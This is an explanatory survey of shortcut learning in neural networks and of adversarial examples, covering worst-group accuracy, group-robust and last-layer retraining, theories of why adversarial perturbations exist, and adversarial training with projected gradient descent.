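Early evidence from realistic images came from a 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually went by the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. This rose to 81.4% when the network was trained instead on ImageNet pictures redrawn in other styles, which destroys the original textures.

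The other figures don't support the idea that texture caused the brittleness and shape cures it. The network trained only on redrawn pictures scored 60.3% on ImageNet, down from 76.0%, and 38.1% on the digitally damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, down from 39.8%. A network trained on both kinds of picture did best on ImageNet-C, with 45.7%, although it followed the shape in only 34.7% of cases. Texture is also real evidence, since wrinkled grey skin usually belongs to an elephant, but it becomes a shortcut where that is no longer true.

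The X-ray case that Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 is less ambiguous. As Geirhos and colleagues describe it, a network detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared in that hospital's scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped the network predict it.

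Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 70% of those from the first show pneumonia but only 5% of those from the second. A network that looks only at the token, and answers "pneumonia" for every patient at the first hospital and "healthy" for every patient at the second, is right 82.5% of the time. But it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones at either hospital, and its answers would be useless at a third. The developers could have found this by measuring accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

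### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues do the equivalent for Waterbirds by dividing the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and reporting accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In one experiment, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but an accuracy of 60.0% on its worst group.

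The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It seems to have learned to use the background for most images and memorised many of the rest. Shortcuts and overfitting are therefore different problems that can occur in the same network. The overfitting is confined to groups too small to affect average accuracy.

Group-robust training changes the goal of training to match the measure. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, the new goal is

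$$\min_w \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(f_w(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. If the average losses in the four groups are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, only the 1.5 counts. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and takes larger training steps on their images.

Group-robust training did not work reliably at first. Once a large network has fitted every training image, the loss is close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss has little further effect. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary and group-robust training. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the network from fitting every image, either by ending training early or by heavily penalising large weights. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ordinary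 training and 86.7% for group-robust training.

The table gives their results after a wider search for good settings. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men make up only about 1% of the training images. The MultiNLI task is to say whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts". The last row gives Kirichenko and colleagues' results for a method described below. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

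| Training method | Images that need group labels to fit the weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 66.4 / 82.8 |
| Ordinary, sampling all groups equally | All training images | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 64.8 / 81.2 |
| Group-robust | All training images | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| Last layer retrained | A small held-out set | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 |

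Group-robust training removed most of the gap on the two image tasks and some of it on MultiNLI. It also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.5 points, which is to be expected because the background helps with 95% of the images.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to which network to choose. In the runs with the heavy penalty, ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 95.7% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 21.3%. Group-robust training produced 96.6% on average and 84.6% on the worst group. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues popularised the term underspecification for this problem, in which several networks perform about equally well on the training data and the ordinary test but behave differently in use.

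### What a developer has to know in advance

Group-robust training requires someone to suspect the background already and to label every training image with its background as well as its bird. The labels don't have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant traits, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But lipstick is still a good indicator of sex, the real shortcut. If nobody had thought to label anything related to sex, the method would have had little information about the shortcut.

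Kirichenko and colleagues need far fewer labels, because they found that networks that rely on shortcuts can still learn the right features. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always predicted the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds images was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features found by earlier layers, gave the background too much weight.

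"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" discarded a trained network's last layer and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The retraining takes minutes, and in the paper's own runs it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

The bird network had an advantage because it had already been trained on ImageNet. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without this pretraining, using images like Shah and colleagues' combinations of digits and photographs. Even when a network's outputs depended only on the digit, the researchers could often use its inner features to identify what the other half of the image showed. The main exception was the hardest case, in which the digit always matched the label and the other half was a photograph of a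 car or truck. A network that doesn't use a feature in its answers may therefore still have learned it, though sometimes it hasn't.

Later tests are less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a version of Waterbirds in which the species within the smallest group differ between training and testing. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, and one that had done very well on the original data lost about 35%. Last-layer retraining also did much worse under a similar change to a set of coloured digits. Using a label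 such as "waterbird on land" fixes the problem for the waterbirds in the sample, but the model may later be used on different ones.

Some methods try to identify the groups without group labels. Just Train Twice trains one network, uses it to pick out training images that are likely exceptions, and gives those images more weight when training a second network. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, according to Kirichenko and colleagues. Its users still need group labels on a separate set of images to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the same is true of virtually all methods in this literature.

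### When nobody can name the shortcut

A harder problem is to train on data from several sources, called domains, and do well on a new one. For example, a developer with photographs, paintings and cartoons might want a model that also recognises sketches. Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for this, most of them designed to keep only the features that work in every training domain. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training under identical conditions, using the seven datasets in their test suite, DomainBed. They held out one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

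Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden domains. The best special method averaged 67.2%, and group-robust training averaged 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing settings, and under each, none of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Their version of ordinary training was strong. It used a larger network than most earlier papers, careful tuning, and random changes to the crop and colours of the training images. Those random changes can remove some shortcuts by themselves, since a network can't rely on colour if the colour keeps changing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that the special methods can never help, and some might gain more from other networks or settings.

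The large gains on Waterbirds are compatible with this result because the two tests give the methods different information. In Waterbirds, the groups identify the shortcut because each label combines the bird with the background, and all four groups appear in training. A domain label such as "painting" doesn't indicate which feature of a painting will mislead a model on sketches, and the training data contains no sketches that could reveal it.

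The role of this knowledge is clearest in one of the seven datasets, which contains coloured digits. The link between colour and label differs from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain, scored 51.8%, about the same as ordinary training's 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz let each method choose its settings using labelled images from the hidden domain, ordinary training rose to 58.5% and invariant risk minimisation to 70.2%. The method could reduce reliance on colour, but only when tuned on data where colour no longer predicted the label as it had in training. A developer with such data could train on it instead of only using it to choose settings.

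### Larger and newer models

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data would stop networks from relying on shortcuts. A web-scale collection includes some cows on beaches, which might help without anyone having to identify the shortcut. But cows usually stand on grass, so a thousand times as many photographs would still mostly show them there. Many other regularities are harder to spot, including fine patterns almost invisible to people, which matter for adversarial examples.

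Enlarging the network without changing the data may even increase its reliance on shortcuts. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites a finding by Sagawa and colleagues that larger models relied more on a shortcut when it carried more signal than the intended feature. This may be because a larger network can more easily memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, as the ResNet-50 apparently did on Waterbirds.

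Recent vision-language models still use shortcuts. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 40 open models whether an object was in a picture. To measure reliance on the scene, they digitally erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether it was there. They subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same picture, so that a general tendency to answer "yes" would not count as reliance on the scene. To measure reliance on text, they pasted words that contradicted the picture onto it and compared the results with those for words that agreed with it.

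The models' reliance scores predicted their errors in other settings. Among nine models not used to design the measure, those that relied more on pasted words were usually misled more often by real stickers (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93). Models that relied more on the scene also reported more objects that were absent from unedited photographs. But a model's reliance on scenes gave little indication of its reliance on text. Among 18 models, the correlation between the two was −0.34, with so much uncertainty that it could be zero.

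A model that gains a new ability, such as reading text in images, can also gain a new shortcut. Mohammad and Younis compared two models on Waterbirds, the older LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and the newer Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion. Misleading text in the image changed only Qwen's answer, while a misleading hint in the question changed only LLaVA's. In the sticker test, LLaVA-1.5 could not read the pasted words, so they could not mislead it.

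This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, since the two models also differ in design and training data. Sun and colleagues found that irrelevant details reduced accuracy less in newer models than in their predecessors. On balance, the evidence suggests that scale has weakened some shortcuts and changed which ones models use, but models still rely on them.

Mohammad and Younis also used their scores to choose a model for a new set of images, by estimating how often each cue would mislead there. When 80% of the questions were misleading, this lowered the chosen model's error rate from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections but, contrary to their prediction, not on a third. The method doesn't run the candidate models on the new images, but somebody has to list the cues beforehand and provide 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate the program that detects them.

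Language models also use shortcuts. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists several, including particular words, the position of the answer in a passage, writing style, and rules of thumb in arithmetic. Another is the overlap of words between two sentences. "The doctor paid the lawyer" and "The lawyer paid the doctor" contain the same words, so a model that relies on overlap would wrongly conclude that one follows from the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, a model from 2018, did better than chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting words such as "not", and fell to chance when researchers removed these cues from the test. A much stronger model may well handle that test without the cues. But they are still common in ordinary text, so a high score on questions that contain them can't establish that a model no longer uses them.

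## Adversarial examples and why they exist

A network that relies on backgrounds makes mistakes when the backgrounds change. An attacker can also fool it with a change to the input too small for a person to notice. Two research groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, demonstrated such inputs, called adversarial examples, in 2013. Researchers still disagree about why they exist, and each explanation suggests a different fix.

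### The formal definition

Let $x$ be an image that a network classifies correctly as $c^*$, and let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability the network gives to class $c$. An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of changes to the numbers that make up the image, such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c\mid x+\delta)\neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon.$$

The first condition is that the network's top answer for the altered image is wrong. The second is that the alteration is small, meaning that its norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers, is at most $\epsilon$. The max norm, written $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The "$L_0$ norm" counts how many numbers changed. A max-norm limit lets an attacker change every pixel a little, while an $L_0$ limit allows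 drastic changes to a few pixels.

The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is a max norm of 8/255. A digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The attacker may therefore change each stored number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall no lower than 0, because attack programs clip the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

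A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker who can change every number by up to 8/255 can move the image an $L_2$ distance of at most $8/255\times\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.7. Two images of random noise are typically about 22.6 apart.

The definition assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the permitted region. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes between a network whose output stays constant throughout that region and one whose output is correct throughout it. The assumption conflates the two, but they differ if a permitted alteration actually turns the cat into something else.

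### Many tiny changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a classifier with no hidden layers, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If $w$ is the list of weights, the score is $w^\top x$, and adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top\eta$. To raise the score as far as a max-norm limit allows, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative one. Every input then pushes the score up, and with $n$ inputs and a mean weight size of $m$ the total change is

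$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n.$$

Networks for ImageNet commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one such network, GoogLeNet, with $\epsilon=0.007$, roughly the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, the score changes by $0.007\times0.01\times150{,}528\approx10.5$, although each input contributes only 0.00007 on average. In a two-class model that uses the logistic function, a rise of 10.5 can take a score from −5 to 5.5, which raises the predicted probability from 0.7% to 99.6%.

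Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because most of the contributions cancel when each input moves up or down by 0.007 at random. When every weight has size 0.01, the typical change is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03, nearly 400 times smaller than the change an attacker can cause.

For the same reason, training a network on noisy images does little to protect it from an attack. In one experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits, an attack fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of images. Two other networks, one trained with each of two kinds of random noise no larger than the attack's changes to the images, still failed on 86.2% and 90.4%.

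Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as a straight line near each image and attacked it in one step:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

This gradient is like the one used in training, but it measures how the loss changes with each pixel instead of each weight. The MNIST figures above come from this attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, with $\epsilon=0.25$. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The ordinary deep network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

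The linear account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The change only has to point in roughly the right direction, and networks trained for the same task seem to learn similar weights. When the deep network and a linear classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is strongly curved and confident only close to patterns it has learned, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The attack also fooled this curved network on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. That suggests building less linear networks, but when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, every network curved enough to resist attack made many errors on its own training data.

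Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that the linear account does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, beat attacks that take one. In a linear model the gradient never changes, so recomputing it would gain nothing. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports a result that also counts against the linear account. The one-step attack caused errors on 63% to 69% of ImageNet images with perturbation limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels, whereas a linear classifier should have done much worse at 32 than at 2.

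The derivation also has a gap, because it takes the weights as given. If we replaced each pixel with four identical ones and divided the network's weights by four, the scores and $\epsilon m n$ would stay the same. A large number of inputs therefore isn't enough to make a network fragile. The network must also have learned weights that add up to a large response to changes people can't see, and the linear account doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

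### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

One possibility is that those directions contain real information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

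$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, passes the first test and fails the second. Suppose we take two measurements, A and B, of every photograph. On A, cats average +1 and dogs −1, with a typical spread of 0.5. On B, cats average +0.01 and dogs −0.01, with a spread of 0.005. Both separate cats from dogs equally well, so accuracy on ordinary photographs gives no reason to prefer A. But a change of 0.02 moves a typical cat to the dog average on B and makes little difference on A.

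Unlike a shortcut, such a feature could be reliable in natural photographs from any source and fail only when somebody tampers with the image.

To find out whether networks use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image in CIFAR-10, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and gave it the new label. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a fresh network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

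In one version, they picked the new class at random, so a picture's visible content gave almost no information about its label. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement. If all dog pictures were relabeled as cats, a network that learned from visible shapes would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

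| Training images and labels | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images (%) | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The networks learned to recognise the new classes from the tiny alterations, so those alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of those classes.

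Ilyas and colleagues adjusted unrelated pictures until they produced the same internal responses as the training images in a network already trained to resist attack. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had good accuracy on both intact and attacked images. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network's responses instead, the new network had good accuracy on intact images but almost no resistance to attack. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the training data rather than the network's design.

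Goh objected that the alterations in the first experiment may also have added faint traces of visible features. He found that these traces could account for a small amount of accuracy when the new labels were random. They are much less likely to explain the 43.7%, because there the visible features of each picture pointed to the wrong class.

A more serious objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them learns nothing that works on real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, and the bugs' failure to transfer fits their theory that an attack transfers when two networks have learned the same fragile features. Among five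 network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Other critics dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which non-robust features count as equal in usefulness to natural ones only if a network can learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features are responses to small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to some hidden code in the pixels.

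The experiment with false labels is hard to dismiss, and its practical consequence doesn't depend on settling these disputes. If fragile patterns improve accuracy, training for accuracy alone will keep producing networks that use them, no matter how accurate those networks become.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

A more pessimistic explanation is that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces gives any classifier this weakness. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. The two classes were points on concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. An attack that only moves a point along its own sphere can't change the point's correct class, so any misclassification it finds is a real error.

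Their network trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction we call "up". A random point on the unit sphere has a typical height of only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, above or below the equator. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the surface and its errors are as far from everything else as possible, packed into a cap around the north pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap must begin at a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.1 away from an error. With error rate $\mu$ and $n$ dimensions, the greatest possible average distance is roughly

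$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises this distance only from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit. Similar geometry applies to strings of $n$ bits. According to *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise an error rate from 1% to 50%.

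The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for the spheres. A simpler network, built from squares of its inputs, learned the task perfectly when given unlimited training points. When it was trained on only a million points, its estimated error rate was $10^{-20}$, but about two-thirds of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the spheres, which classifies a new point by checking which training points lie within a set distance of it.

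Real data may leave even more room to improve robustness. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3. So at least for handwritten digits, geometry does not require errors to be as close as they are.

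Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved theorems that don't require the classifier to make errors on ordinary data. The theorems have three premises. The classifier must give a label to every possible image, including noise. The class in question must take up no more than half of the space of possible images, which is true of all classes except possibly one. And the images in that class must not be too concentrated. The last premise enters through $U_c$, the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over all possible images. For $L_2$ changes of size $\epsilon$, the probability that a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example is at least

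$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If the class were spread evenly, $U_c$ would be 1, and a change of size 1 would be enough for 99.97% of its images. But if the class confines each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to half its range and is otherwise random, $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing for changes smaller than about 18.4. The 8/255 limit allows changes of at most about 1.7. Photographs are far more concentrated than this, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues also note that their guarantee is particularly weak for the max norm, the measure attackers use most often.

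They also found that having more dimensions does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. When they enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, the unavoidable $L_2$ perturbation grew in step with the image, so the task was no harder in principle. An ordinary network did become much easier to fool, which they attribute to weak training. Even after training on attacked images, however, networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same number of dimensions. They suspect that complex images have worse limits on robustness, though nobody can compute $U_c$ for real photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

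A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to people, but the perturbations that fool networks mostly don't fool people, though people are somewhat susceptible. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) makes this objection to a related theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes that a smooth function generates images from normally distributed random numbers. People seem to be robust classifiers with a low, though not zero, error rate. So either the theorems' premises are false for photographs, or the perturbations that the theorems guarantee are larger than the ones that fool networks. Two of Shafahi and colleagues' premises look doubtful, because photographs are highly concentrated and people see most patterns of pixels as noise instead of sorting every pattern into a class.

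*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a limit that holds even for a classifier with no ordinary errors. If an attacker can turn a cat picture and a dog picture into the same image, no classifier can be right about both. But people can still name the object in most attacked photographs, so such overlaps can't be common at the usual limits on how much an attacker may change an image. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice. The theorems do not rule out a robust classifier for photographs, and human vision is fairly good evidence that one exists.

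### Networks that see cats in noise

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they look for it in a network's categories instead of in the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to it:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image. To sample the manifold for "cat", they generate an image of random noise, use the gradient to change it in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", clip the values to the valid range, and repeat until the probability passes 0.9. Each new noise image gives another sample.

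They then measure the number of dimensions over which the samples spread. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$-th principal direction, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of samples varies in. It is 10 when the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the samples for each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10, or a dimension of about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. The gap was similarly large for CLIP, whose samples had more than 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528. A prompt of random letters gave about the same figure as "a photo of a bedroom",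 and the samples for both looked like noise.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found an early sign that networks can be confident about inputs unlike their training data. They fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and it gave one of the ten digits a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases. Ordinary training never includes such noise, so the loss does nothing to discourage confident answers to it.

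A manifold with so many dimensions should pass close to any image, including a photograph of a dog. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues model the manifold as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the $D$-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

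where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount of 1/6 on average. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts. In the other $d$ directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's edge counts. With $D=3072$, the first term is about 509 for a manifold of 20 dimensions and 2 for one of 3,060. In the paper's simulation, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gained dimensions.

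The toy model doesn't by itself produce invisible attacks, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times what the 8/255 limit allows. In real networks, the measured squared distance fell towards zero for the manifolds with the most dimensions. Those measurements started from noise, but distances from photographs were only slightly shorter and followed the same pattern across networks.

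The theory predicts that networks with smaller manifolds should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. They give no coefficient, but they found a similar correlation on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above those of photographs. In one of these networks, samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse.

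A correlation can't show that shrinking the manifold makes a network robust. Robust networks have usually been trained on attacked images, which could make them resistant and shrink their manifolds as a side effect. The 0.9 confidence threshold may also contribute to the correlation. By the paper's figures, robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. Robust networks therefore reach 0.9 less often, so the threshold selects a smaller set of images for them.

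The sampling method could also exaggerate the link. Every search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a small change, and the samples keep most of the noise's dimensions regardless of the manifold's shape. The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because the figure of 10 to 20 is for photographs. People can also recognise a cat in a sketch, a negative or a grainy print, so the set of images they would call a cat is larger than the set of cat photographs.

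The explanation is also partly circular. If every image lies very close to a region that the network confidently calls "cat", then adversarial examples exist almost by definition, and we still need to know why training makes the region so large. Invisible but predictive features could be part of the answer, since a network that responds to them will also respond to them in noise. Salvatore and colleagues think their finding counts against this, because robust networks compress the whole manifold rather than just ignoring particular features. But a network that ignores thousands of fragile features might well look as if it is compressing the manifold.

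A better test would be to train networks to have small manifolds without using any attacked images, and then measure their robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues tried something related in 2014 by training a network not to classify random noise as digits. It made no errors on new noise of the same kind, but a single gradient step applied to that noise could still make the network classify it as a digit.

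## Defences against adversarial examples and how far they have come

Training a network on random noise does little to protect it from noise that an attacker has adjusted. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, trains the network on the attacker's images instead. Its goal is to find the weights $w$ that minimise the worst-case loss from the first section:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

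The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ in the inner maximum, and the developer chooses the weights in the outer minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues tried training this way in 2014 with their one-step attack. Madry and colleagues made it much more dependable in 2017 by using a multi-step attack.

### One step of adversarial training

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. This starts from a small random perturbation and repeats

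$$\delta_t=\operatorname{proj}\Big(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_w(x+\delta_{t-1}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and "proj" pulls any change that exceeds the limit back to it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2/255 each. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse, one training step goes as follows:

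1. Add a random perturbation within the limit. A red value of 120 might start at 123.
2. Compute how the loss would change with each of the image's 3,072 numbers. If a higher red value would raise the loss, add 2 to it, giving 125.
3. Repeat until ten steps are done. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the red value goes to 127 and then to 129, which is over the limit, so the projection returns it to 128.
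4. Keep the label "horse", compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked image with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step to lower that loss.

The attack is then repeated on the updated network with the next images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Faster versions of adversarial training use fewer attack steps, often only one, but they risk catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks with no warning in the training loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast setup that collapses in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and the networks correctly classified 50.45% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. The only method that did better in that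 comparison needed several times as much computation.

### Defences that only looked strong

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to adversarial training, but a large share failed as soon as someone attacked them properly. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the defence appears to work, but images that fool the network still exist.

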